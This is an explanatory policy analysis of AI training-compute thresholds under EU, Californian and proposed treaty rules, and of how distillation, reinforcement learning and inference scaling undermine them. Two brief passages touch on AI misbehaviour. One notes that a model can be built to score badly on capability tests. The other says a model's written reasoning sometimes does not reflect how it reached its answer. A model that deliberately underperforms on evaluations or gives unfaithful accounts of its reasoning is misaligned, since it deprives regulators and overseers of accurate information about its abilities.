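Many student models start as another company's open model. The European Commission treats the company that modifies a model as responsible for the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

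Distillation changes a model a great deal with far less compute than that. DeepSeek made its 32-billion-parameter R1 student from an Alibaba model that probably took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. A third of that is about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, but DeepSeek used only about 2 × 10^21, or 0.1% of the original compute, to train the student. In the mathematics contest, the student nearly matched the intermediate version of R1 that had generated its reasoning examples, though it was further behind in science. The Commission's indicative one-third threshold would not make DeepSeek responsible for the student under the Act.

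Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. If a separate company had turned GPT-4o into o1, its reasoning training would probably have taken less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, well short of a third, even though o1 was much more capable.

Compute is only an indication here, and the Commission could still decide that a change in a model's abilities is significant. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the criterion as "primarily forward-looking". It chose a relative measure so that companies modifying small models would not face a higher bar than companies modifying large ones.

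### How many models the laws cover

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and the number must be considerably higher now. Far fewer are above 10^26, among them Grok 4 and, by rough estimates, GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra. Most developers don't publish their compute, so the placement of some models in both groups is a guess.

These are counts of products. The number of models in the European legal sense is probably smaller, because the Commission treats everything a developer makes from one pretraining run as one model, even if the products have different names. It chose this rule for legal certainty, since outsiders and even regulators would struggle to say which updates make a new model.

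The rule also affects when duties begin. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act. The European Commission accepts that a model released today may also qualify for this delay if it comes from an older pretraining run. Any product that OpenAI released during its 14 months without a new base model would get the extra time if it came from the same pretraining run as a model already on the market before 2 August 2025, however much reinforcement learning OpenAI had added. As developers put more effort into post-training, the law may treat more of their new products as old models.

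The European Commission does not seem to have designated any model on the basis of the model's capabilities. *Article 52* of the AI Act, which the Commission reproduces online, requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's July press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), names no models and reports that the scientific panel, which can recommend designations, had only recently met for the first time.

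Officials know which companies they consider covered. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in dealings with European regulators, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that officials sent developers of general-purpose models their first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant developers have signed its voluntary code of practice, and that it prefers technical discussions with them to formal enforcement.

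## Do training-compute thresholds still work as a first filter?

Critics of compute thresholds point to capable models that fall below them. Defenders reply that nobody designed the thresholds to catch every dangerous model. The two sides often have different purposes in mind. A threshold can identify the few most advanced models of the day so that officials can examine them. It can serve as a proxy for a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Or it can be a legal limit on how much compute anyone may use to train a model.

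When developers improve models by means other than more training compute, compute thresholds remain most reliable as a first filter, because the companies that find these methods have also gone on to train larger models. Thresholds soon become inaccurate as a marker of a fixed capability level. The problem is worst when a threshold is used to prohibit models, because it is just as inaccurate and missing a model has far worse consequences.

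### The case for a filter

Heim and Koessler, the main defenders of compute thresholds, see them as an "initial filter". A threshold should alert officials to models that might cause large-scale harm and make developers spend enough on investigating that risk. In their view, the precautions a developer must then take should depend mostly on tests of the model. They would let developers drop any precautions imposed because of compute alone once these turn out to be unnecessary.

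Supporters of compute thresholds accept that capability tests track risk better. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they want the first filter to use compute, which is known early, can be checked by outsiders and is tied to cost. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, takes the same position and adds that a law needs a way to update the threshold.

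Parts of this defence are out of date. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later training usually took about 1% as much compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. A year later, xAI reportedly used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, according to Ord's report for GovAI. The European and Californian laws, which count both, have held up better than that recommendation. Outside checks on compute figures are possible but rare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that all three rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

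### Where the savings go

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which could weaken any compute threshold, depending on what developers do with the savings. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer gets more performance from the same budget (the performance effect). The biggest spender therefore reaches a new ability first and is well ahead by the time a smaller developer reaches it.

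The table illustrates this with assumed figures. Training a model to have a given ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and better methods cut that to a third each year. The largest training run starts at 10^27 FLOP and triples each year, the slower rate that may apply once training runs can't get any longer.

| Year | Compute needed for the ability (FLOP) | Largest run (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
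| 0 | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^27 | 90 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^27 | 810 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 7,300 |

A training-compute threshold of 10^25 covers the largest run every year, by a growing margin, but by year 3 it no longer covers every model with the ability.

Developers seem to be reinvesting. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023, and reports that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the largest estimated training run to date and finds exponential growth up to August 2026. This evidence is inconclusive, because the spending also covers serving customers and a chart of the largest run so far can never go down. The chart also doesn't show whether the largest run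 produced the best model, which in 2024 and 2025 it often didn't. Epoch AI noted, for example, that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than twice GPT-4's compute without clearly beating rivals' best models.

Reinvestment doesn't help a rule about a fixed ability. Epoch AI found that abilities which first appear in the leading models are likely to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that can run on a personal computer. To keep up, officials would have to lower the threshold every year, until it covered universities and hobbyists. But Epoch AI also points out that a fixed threshold covers more and more models as compute gets cheaper. A rule about only the most advanced models therefore needs a rising threshold, so one threshold can't serve both kinds of rule for long.

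Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, described this dilemma in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after OpenAI released o1 in 2024. His example was GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months after its release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks. Ball thought a threshold was fine for a temporary purpose, such as making sure that the four largest American developers talked to the government, but he expected it to fail as the basis of lasting rules that cost developers money. The second claim is too broad, because a company that trains the largest models is easy to identify by compute however much its duties cost. Higher compliance costs do make it more expensive to cover a model by mistake.

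### Compute, capability and risk

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the more basic objection in a 2024 essay that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on the essay, argues that more compute doesn't always make a model more capable, because better data, better designs and later training also matter. It adds that a more capable model isn't always riskier, because risk also depends on the training data, the safety work and how people use the model. The primer contrasts compute thresholds with those for low birth weight, which doctors have good evidence predicts harm. Cohere sells AI models, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but that doesn't make the evidence wrong.

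In one of its examples, Falcon, a model with 180 billion parameters, did worse than a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. In another, Cohere's own Aya 23, also with 8 billion, beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But both examples compare an older model with a newer one, and comparing parameters exaggerates the difference in compute because developers now train small models on far more text. None of the four models is on Epoch AI's 2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The examples show that compute is a poor way to rank models of different ages, but not that a model below the threshold was among the best in the world.

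The primer also said that no existing model was likely to meet the current thresholds. That was plausible for the American threshold of 10^26 operations but probably wrong for the European one of 10^25, since Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25.

The objection about risk is harder to answer, and Heim and Koessler mostly concede it. They say that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute, which leaves harms such as biased hiring software to other laws. A first filter can tolerate a loose link between compute and risk, provided that it catches most of the models officials want to examine and that those models are then tested. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report written before the state passed SB 53, calls useful thresholds "pragmatic compromises" between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Hooker's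 argument is strongest against laws that use a compute threshold without testing the models above it.

### Inference, scattered data centres and new competitors

Ord's argument about inference concerns models just below the threshold. He suggested that OpenAI's deep research tool, built on o3, might outperform a system pretrained with 10^26 FLOP despite using less pretraining compute. The test scores that Ruiloba Portilla analysed support a milder version, in which extra inference blurs the threshold by perhaps a factor of ten for some tasks and also helps the largest models. Ord concluded that his argument didn't necessarily mean abandoning thresholds.

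Inference compute matters less for models the filter catches, because the European code of practice requires developers to account for it when they assess those models. Tests can then show what long reasoning adds, but a model the filter misses may never undergo them. Ansari similarly concludes that thresholds are useful for screening models at the training stage but don't govern what happens afterwards.

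Ball's other worry was decentralised training, in which a developer spreads one training run over several data centres. Developers have ordinary reasons to do this, since five two-gigawatt sites are easier to supply with electricity than one ten-gigawatt site. Ball warned that a rule which counts a customer's use at a single data centre would cover only part of such a run. The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power partly addresses this by adding together data centres that share work over a network. The European and Californian laws count the operations behind the model wherever they happen, so spreading the run doesn't change the total, but it does make the total harder to verify from outside. Ball said he wasn't worried about the leading companies hiding their runs. The difficulty is greater for a treaty, because it requires finding developers who don't report.

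Caputo expected the field of leading developers to change. He called the most capability that developers can get by scaling pretraining alone, given limits on data and other resources, the "pretraining frontier". If that limit held and progress came from other methods, many more companies could build leading models. Officials could then no longer rely on knowing the handful of firms that matter, an assumption on which he thought the European system was implicitly based. He was writing in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek had provided a good example. Since then the largest developers have gone back to bigger runs, and the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index in November 2026 come from Anthropic and OpenAI. More companies can now build models that are several months behind the best, which is a serious problem for a rule meant to cover every model with a given ability but less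 of a problem for one meant to cover only the leaders.

### What a failure would look like

The filter would clearly have failed if a top-ranked model had been trained with less compute than the threshold. The failure would be worse if the model's developer had no other model above the threshold, because officials might then not know which developer to ask. Three models come close to being such a case.

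DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest test case for the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because it matched o1 with about a third of that compute. It came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, and as far as outsiders know, DeepSeek had no larger model. R1 wasn't the best model at the time, since OpenAI had already shown results from o3. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as anything no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, and R1 easily meets that definition. The threshold therefore missed an important model if its purpose is to catch every model near the frontier, though not if its purpose is to catch only the best one.

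GPT-5 is the best candidate for a failure of the 10^26-operation threshold. It was the new state of the art in August 2025 and very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's database puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, which would place GPT-5 well below the threshold. But Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 took only slightly less compute to train than Grok 4, which is estimated at 5 × 10^26, so GPT-5 could be on either side. If it was below, the threshold California was about to adopt would have left out the leading model, though OpenAI would still have been easy to identify.

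OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, judging by its size. It was strong at mathematics, but OpenAI already had several models above that threshold.

At the end of 2026, no model at the very top is known to have been trained with less compute than the American threshold. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the training compute for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that lead Epoch AI's index. Rough estimates for earlier models from the same companies, Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, are 10^27 operations or more, at least ten times that threshold.

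When a developer publishes too little to calculate training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores, which makes an unusually efficient model look as if it used more compute than it did. Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that it thought were below 10^25, though it couldn't rule out that they were above it. Estimates made this way can't reveal a capable model with little training compute, because the method treats high scores as a sign of high compute. R1 stands out partly because DeepSeek published enough for others to calculate its training compute.

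### Thresholds as prohibitions

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes using compute for a much harder task. The paper, from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls for a treaty led by the United States and China to halt progress towards AI that could defeat humanity.

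| Training run | Rule in the proposed treaty |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and it may use only listed methods |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to reach the monitored range by accident. The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the European threshold, and would have made DeepSeek's V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, illegal. There is a separate limit on further training because developers had already made 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these are free to download and could not be recalled under a treaty.

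The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but like Heim and Koessler, they turned to compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The comparison is weaker than it looks because kilotons measure the explosion itself, while FLOP measures only what goes into a model. A better training method can produce a much stronger model from the same 10^24 FLOP.

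How low a threshold should be depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a model has a probability p of being dangerous, missing a dangerous model costs M, and covering a harmless one costs F. Covering the model is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

Under a duty to notify, a false alarm leads to some paperwork and testing. A miss leaves officials without a report and some test results, which they may still get later. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule should cover models with more than about a 5% chance of being dangerous. Under a prohibition, a false alarm means losing a useful model, but no later step can catch the filter's mistakes. The MIRI team believes that one superintelligent system could kill everyone, and writes that its creation "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule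 should cover any model with more than a 0.01% chance of being dangerous.

Proposals for international agreements differ widely on how much training compute to prohibit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify an amount: 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27, a thousandfold range.

A ban also stops the reinvestment that protects a filter. If nobody may train above 10^24 FLOP, a developer who wants a better model has to improve its methods, its data or its use of inference. The largest run is then a poor guide to who has the best model. The limit would also have to change to stay safe, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), another proposal for a pause, concedes that better methods would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete.

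Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, which would require inspectors to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Inspectors who start with groups of 16 H100s would have to monitor single chips after three years. Their draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods. They say this is normally a bad idea but see no alternative, partly because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

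The limit on further training works well for reinforcement learning but poorly for distillation. R1's later training stages took about 5% as much compute as V3's pretraining, or roughly 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is just over the limit. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on R1's answers took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, too little even to require monitoring. Distillation rarely takes a model far beyond its teacher, so without new teachers, the gains would be limited to roughly what existing models can do. The weakness grows with each stronger model that developers release before a treaty takes effect.

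The treaty doesn't limit inference by existing models. Its drafters say that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, governments would have to control inference too, with more intrusive inspections. In 2025 they judged that the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but named inference scaling as an early sign that the technical conditions might change. The treaty's technical director could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep them lower for more than thirty days.

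## How can a trigger be written to expect substitution?

The emergency power in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty only allows lowering a numerical threshold, which does little once developers switch to an input that the rule doesn't measure. Lawmakers can also change what a trigger measures, whom it applies to, or how much it leaves to officials' judgement.

Three invented companies illustrate the differences. Summit trains one very large model. Marathon trains a small model and runs it for a long time on every task. Echo trains a student model on answers from a larger teacher model, which it built itself and doesn't sell. In this example, each company's system has the ability that worries the regulator, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, so an ideal trigger would cover all three.

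| | Summit | Marathon | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute by the European Commission's rules (FLOP) | 2 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Compute including experiments, helper models and any teacher (FLOP) | 5 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^24 | 6.85 × 10^25 |
| Inference per task (tokens) | 100,000 | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Research spending a year | $5 billion | $50 million | $300 million |

Echo has the same compute totals as the student in the earlier worked count. Europe's present threshold of 10^25 covers only Summit.

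### Counting more of the compute

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers count everything they spend on a project, including preparing data, training a teacher model and running experiments that they later abandon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI companies, had recommended counting only the complete training run.

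Casper and colleagues would allow two exemptions. Developers could leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, if they justify this in a report auditors can check. They could also leave out the compute behind open models and datasets that they got free from others. Often nobody can trace that compute, and anyone can use those resources. A resource that the same developer had released within about six months would still count.

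Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's research service, disagree with the safety exemption because safety training often also improves a model's abilities. They would also count less of the teacher's compute, including what is used to run the finished teacher but not what was used to train it. When a developer combines several existing models into one, they would count only the largest, so ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26. They accept that this could leave compute uncounted if developers began to combine many models of similar size.

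A wide count can be easier to measure than a narrow one. Chip logs record how much work was done but don't show which technique it was for when two run on the same chip, so excluding any technique requires extra bookkeeping. Compute used by bought-in services is harder to measure, because a developer doesn't know how much another company used to answer its questions. Casper and colleagues would estimate it from the price. At the rate DeepSeek paid for V3's pretraining, about $2 million per 10^24 FLOP, a $1 million bill would correspond to at most 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and probably much less, since the bill includes the seller's profit.

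Counting all upstream compute puts Echo above the European threshold only because Echo trained its own teacher. If it had bought the answers from another company or downloaded an open teacher, the teacher's training would not count and Echo would be below the threshold, even though its student would be just as capable. Marathon stays below the threshold under any of these counts because most of its compute comes after release.

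The widest count also causes false alarms. A company that used ten times as much compute on experiments as on its final run would pass 10^25 with a final run of only 10^24. Lawmakers who adopted this count would need a higher threshold and could no longer compare new totals with old ones.

### Joining several measures

Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the duties. Text written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while text written by models is cheap but takes a lot. A developer who switches from one to the other could therefore be low on one measure and high on the other.

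Joining two measures with "or" misses fewer dangerous systems but wrongly covers more harmless ones, and joining them with "and" does the opposite. For example, if each measure alone misses 20% of dangerous systems and wrongly covers 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent, a rule using "or" misses 4% and wrongly covers 19%, while a rule using "and" misses 36% and wrongly covers 1%.

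| Rule | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| One measure | 20% | 10% |
| Either measure ("or") | 4% | 19% |
| Both measures ("and") | 36% | 1% |

Cost and compute are closely linked, because most of the cost is the price of the compute. If they always failed in the same cases, all three rows would be identical. A second measure is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first, as test scores or numbers of users might.

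The American chip limits of 2022 and California's duty to publish a safety framework join their conditions with "and", while the chip limits of 2023 use "or".

Erben and colleagues doubt that cost thresholds add much. They put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million, while DeepSeek's stated cost of training V3 implies about $20 million, so the conversion from compute to cost is uncertain. Nobody has settled whether the total should include salaries or experiments. The price of compute also falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a fixed sum buys about 2.5 times as much after three years. A threshold that allows more compute over time would suit a rule about the most advanced models, but the compute used in the largest training runs grows much faster.

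In the example, suppose a company must comply if it exceeds 10^25 FLOP by the Commission's count or spends $100 million developing the model. At DeepSeek's price, Echo's full total comes to about $137 million, so the "or" rule covers it. Marathon's comes to about $12 million. If the rule used "and" instead of "or", it would cover only Summit.

### Tying the threshold to the largest run

Lawmakers could also write a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, compared such a rule with fixed thresholds. They projected that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and assigned 30–40% of it to training models for release. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions that developers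 had used from 2017 to 2023.

"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" forecasts a median of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (range 103 to 306), and 81 with more than 10^26 (range 45 to 148). It also forecasts a median of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run (range 6 to 35).

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the counts for fixed thresholds are cumulative and the count for the relative threshold covers a single year. Subtracting each year's cumulative median from the next year's gives a rough annual figure for the fixed thresholds.

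| New models in the year (median) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

So the relative rule would cover about a third as many new models in 2028 as the 10^25 threshold, a smaller gap than 15 against 165 suggests. Its stability also comes largely from Kumar and Manning's assumption that compute will be divided among models, according to their size relative to the largest, as it was in earlier years. If companies put their effort into many mid-sized models, as some did in 2024 and 2025, the number close in size to the largest could change a good deal. The forecast's ranges contained the actual counts for 2020–2023, but Kumar and Manning had used those same years to build the model.

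A relative threshold usefully keeps officials' workload steady, but it does little about substitution. Summit's run of 2 × 10^27 would set the threshold at 2 × 10^26, far above both Marathon and Echo. The rule would also have narrowly missed a real model, DeepSeek's R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24. When R1 came out in January 2025, the largest run that Kumar and Manning listed was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. A margin of one and a half orders of magnitude, or about 32-fold, would have covered R1. Kumar and Manning expect that margin to cover 20 to 24 models a year, about eight more than the tenfold margin.

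Erben and colleagues have other objections. Developers couldn't be sure, when planning a model, whether it would end up above the threshold. The leading companies might choose what to disclose based on how it would move the threshold. One enormous run could remove the duties from models that were among the best the day before, unless the law kept a model covered once it had qualified. And officials would need reliable figures for the largest run, which Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish.

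### Regulating the developer

Two models from the same company may differ only by a little fine-tuning, so Casper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers might regulate developers or families of models, though they leave the details to others. A law could, for instance, cover everything built by any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

A spending trigger doesn't depend on how a company divides its effort. OpenAI's projected research spending still rose in the year of GPT-5, so a spending trigger would have covered that model without anyone estimating its compute. It would also cover a distilled model, or a model that reasons for hours, if a large company had made it.

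Summit is well above the $1 billion threshold, while Marathon and Echo are far below it, so the design misses both. It works best if the dangerous systems come from the richest companies, but R1 showed that a company with a cheap training run can get within months of those companies. Lowering the threshold to $40 million would cover Marathon, along with many companies that build nothing dangerous.

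Revenue is easier to check than research spending, because auditors already examine it, but a start-up can raise enough money to train a leading model before it sells anything. Research spending reflects capability more directly, but companies would have to agree on what counts as AI research. Either way, the law would need to include the revenue or spending of subsidiaries and partners in a company's total. Casper and colleagues do this by treating companies in a formal partnership as a single developer.

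A developer trigger also covers harmless models, such as a large company's translation tool. Lawmakers can limit that burden by putting general duties on the company, such as publishing a safety framework and protecting whistleblowers, and requiring expensive tests only for its strongest models.

### Testing at several inference budgets

Officials could also test for the ability itself, but a score depends on how much inference the testers allow. Testers examine a model at one inference budget before release, and then a customer runs it at a much larger one. Caparelli Piochi calls this problem evaluation staleness and proposes testing for dangerous abilities at the largest budget that customers will be able to use.

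In the invented formula used earlier, a system's score is log10(training compute) + 0.7 × log10(inference compute), and the regulator worries about scores of 25.5 or more. Marathon's model scores 24.6 with a standard budget of 100,000 tokens, 25.3 at ten times that budget, and 26.0 at a hundred times, which is the amount Marathon uses. A regulator who tested only at the first two budgets would clear it. The formula would give Echo's model only 24.9 because it leaves out the teacher, but a test would measure what the model had learned from the teacher. If that brings its score to 25.6, the model fails at the standard budget.

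Testers also have to allow for falling prices. At the rate of decline Epoch AI estimates, testing at ten times the largest budget on offer would cover roughly a year of price drops. If the score is still rising at the highest budget tested, as it was for most models in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, the result is only a lower bound on the model's capability, and officials shouldn't treat it as clearance.

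The compute for testing is affordable. Suppose testers give Marathon's model 100 tasks, with five attempts at each and 100 million tokens per attempt. If the model follows the Chinchilla recipe, it has about 180 billion parameters, and the test would cost about $37,000 at the price DeepSeek paid for training compute. The real price would be higher, and testing Summit's larger model would cost about twenty times as much. Skilled testers and good tasks are probably scarcer than chips.

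Tests also come only after training, and a developer can build a model to score badly on them. Erben and colleagues add that small changes to a prompt can change the score, and that a low score may mean only that the testers didn't find the right approach. They suggest combining many different benchmarks into one score, which makes any single weak test matter less. No official European standard fixes the budgets either. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission hadn't yet asked the standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models and was pointing developers to its code of practice instead.

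Above all, somebody has to decide which models to test. Marathon and Echo would fail the test, but nothing in Europe currently requires either company to take it.

### Designating models case by case

The European Commission can already designate a model below the threshold, and Erben and colleagues rely heavily on this power. They argue that even if small models increasingly match large ones, officials can designate the few that pose a systemic risk without lowering the threshold for everyone.

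In principle this covers all three companies and techniques nobody has thought of yet. But officials have to notice the model first, and Marathon might sell to a few dozen customers for a year before anyone in Brussels hears of it. Officials then have to collect evidence and defend their decision if the company objects. Developers can't tell in advance whether they will have to comply.

The work also takes staff, and Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the European evaluation unit had 36. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, although the EU treats closely related products as one model and leaves out those not sold in Europe. A unit that size could hardly examine each of these thoroughly and also search for capable models below the threshold.

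The Commission has also moved the criteria for designating models down its list of priorities for the year, according to an internal document reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Officials can still use the list in the Act's Annex XIII, but without more precise criteria, each designation would be harder to predict and easier to challenge.

### Putting duties on inference

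*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of performance should include inference, because inference can partly replace training. Erben and colleagues leave inference after release out of their threshold, because the companies that use a model usually decide how much to run it. Duties on inference would therefore have to apply to whoever runs the model as well as whoever trained it.

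Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one model call. Auditors would check the declaration against signed technical specifications and logs. For high-risk uses, providers would also keep the model's full written reasoning and show it to auditors on request. Those records are useful only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and researchers have found that it sometimes doesn't.

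A limit on each call can understate what an agent uses, because a single task may take hundreds of calls. Marathon could use its 10 million tokens in 200 calls of 50,000 each and truthfully declare a budget of 50,000. A declaration would therefore have to cover the whole task, including calls to other models, and companies would need a common definition of where a task begins and ends.

Ansari has made the most systematic list of what is technically possible. His taxonomy sorts twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each from 1, for technology that a major provider already uses, to 4, for an academic idea that nobody has built. Fifteen have a working commercial basis, which means that the underlying technology exists, but not necessarily that a regulator could rely on it. A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty, agreed on five and was one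 step more cautious on the other two.

Ansari also considers who might resist each mechanism, covering four roles (the model's developer, the company running it, the user, and anyone who later modifies it) at three levels of skill and resources. The mechanisms work when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. None is adequate if a well-resourced government runs the model. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model, though controls in the surrounding platform can survive.

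The most familiar mechanism is an identity check, like the one banks must run on their customers. Some writers would require the same of companies that rent out computing power. This is practical for training, where a few large customers book chips for months. It is harder for inference, which involves a huge number of small, automated requests from many customers, and checking the content of those requests intrudes far more on privacy than recording the size of a training run.

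Open models are the largest gap. Once a model can be downloaded, each user chooses how long to run it, and no provider can declare or limit the inference budget. Caparelli Piochi would instead have the developer describe the effect of larger budgets in the model's documentation. The paper also notes that inference duties don't cover distillation, since a student model can acquire its teacher's ability without using much inference. It suggests that developers disclose which models theirs learned from.

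In the example, a duty on any service that uses more than 1 million tokens on a task would cover Marathon but miss Summit and Echo. It would also cover many ordinary coding tools, since evaluators already allow up to 16 million tokens per task on some software-engineering tests. That many false alarms would be tolerable only if the duty were light, such as making a declaration and keeping a record.

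### The three companies under each design

The companies are invented, and the verdicts below are inferences from how each design works, not results that anyone has published.

| Design | Trigger | Summit | Marathon | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider counting | 10^25 FLOP, with everything upstream | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Two measures, "or" | 10^25 FLOP by the Commission's count, or $100 million | Covered | Missed | Covered |
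| Two measures, "and" | Both of the above | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Relative threshold | A tenth of the largest run | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Developer | $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Capability tests | A score of 25.5 at any budget up to 100 times the standard | Covered | Covered if tested | Covered if tested |
| Designation | Officials' judgement | Covered | Covered if noticed | Covered if noticed |
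| Inference duty | 1 million tokens per task | Missed | Covered | Missed |

Almost any trigger covers the company with the very large training run. Marathon's heavy inference and Echo's distillation need different remedies, because a broader count of training compute would not cover Marathon and a duty on inference would not cover Echo.

A rule that joined the wide count and the inference duty with "or" would cover all three companies without testing anybody, but it would also cover every company with a long-running coding agent. If the regulator used the two measures only to choose which models to test, the burden on those companies would stay small, but the regulator would need far more testers than the EU has now.

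The verdicts on Marathon and Echo depend on the numbers chosen. If Marathon's model had taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the current European threshold would cover it. Developers who rely on substitution can be above or below a threshold.

### Updating the number

Any of these designs that includes a number will need that number updated from time to time. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They were outside experts, and their advice doesn't represent the Commission's position.

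Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that about 17 new models would exceed the new threshold of 10^26 in 2026, which is within the target, but 23 would in 2027 and 34 in 2028. By then, only a threshold near 10^27 would bring the number back to about 17. Such forecasts are very uncertain, though. Erben and colleagues' estimates for the total above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 models to about 2,000.

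A higher threshold would also miss more models because of substitution. Echo would fall below 10^26 even under the widest count, which gives a full upstream total of 6.85 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would leave the Commission to decide whether to designate such models.

They considered three ways of keeping a threshold current:

- A formula, such as a tenth of the largest run, adjusts automatically but has the weaknesses of any relative threshold.
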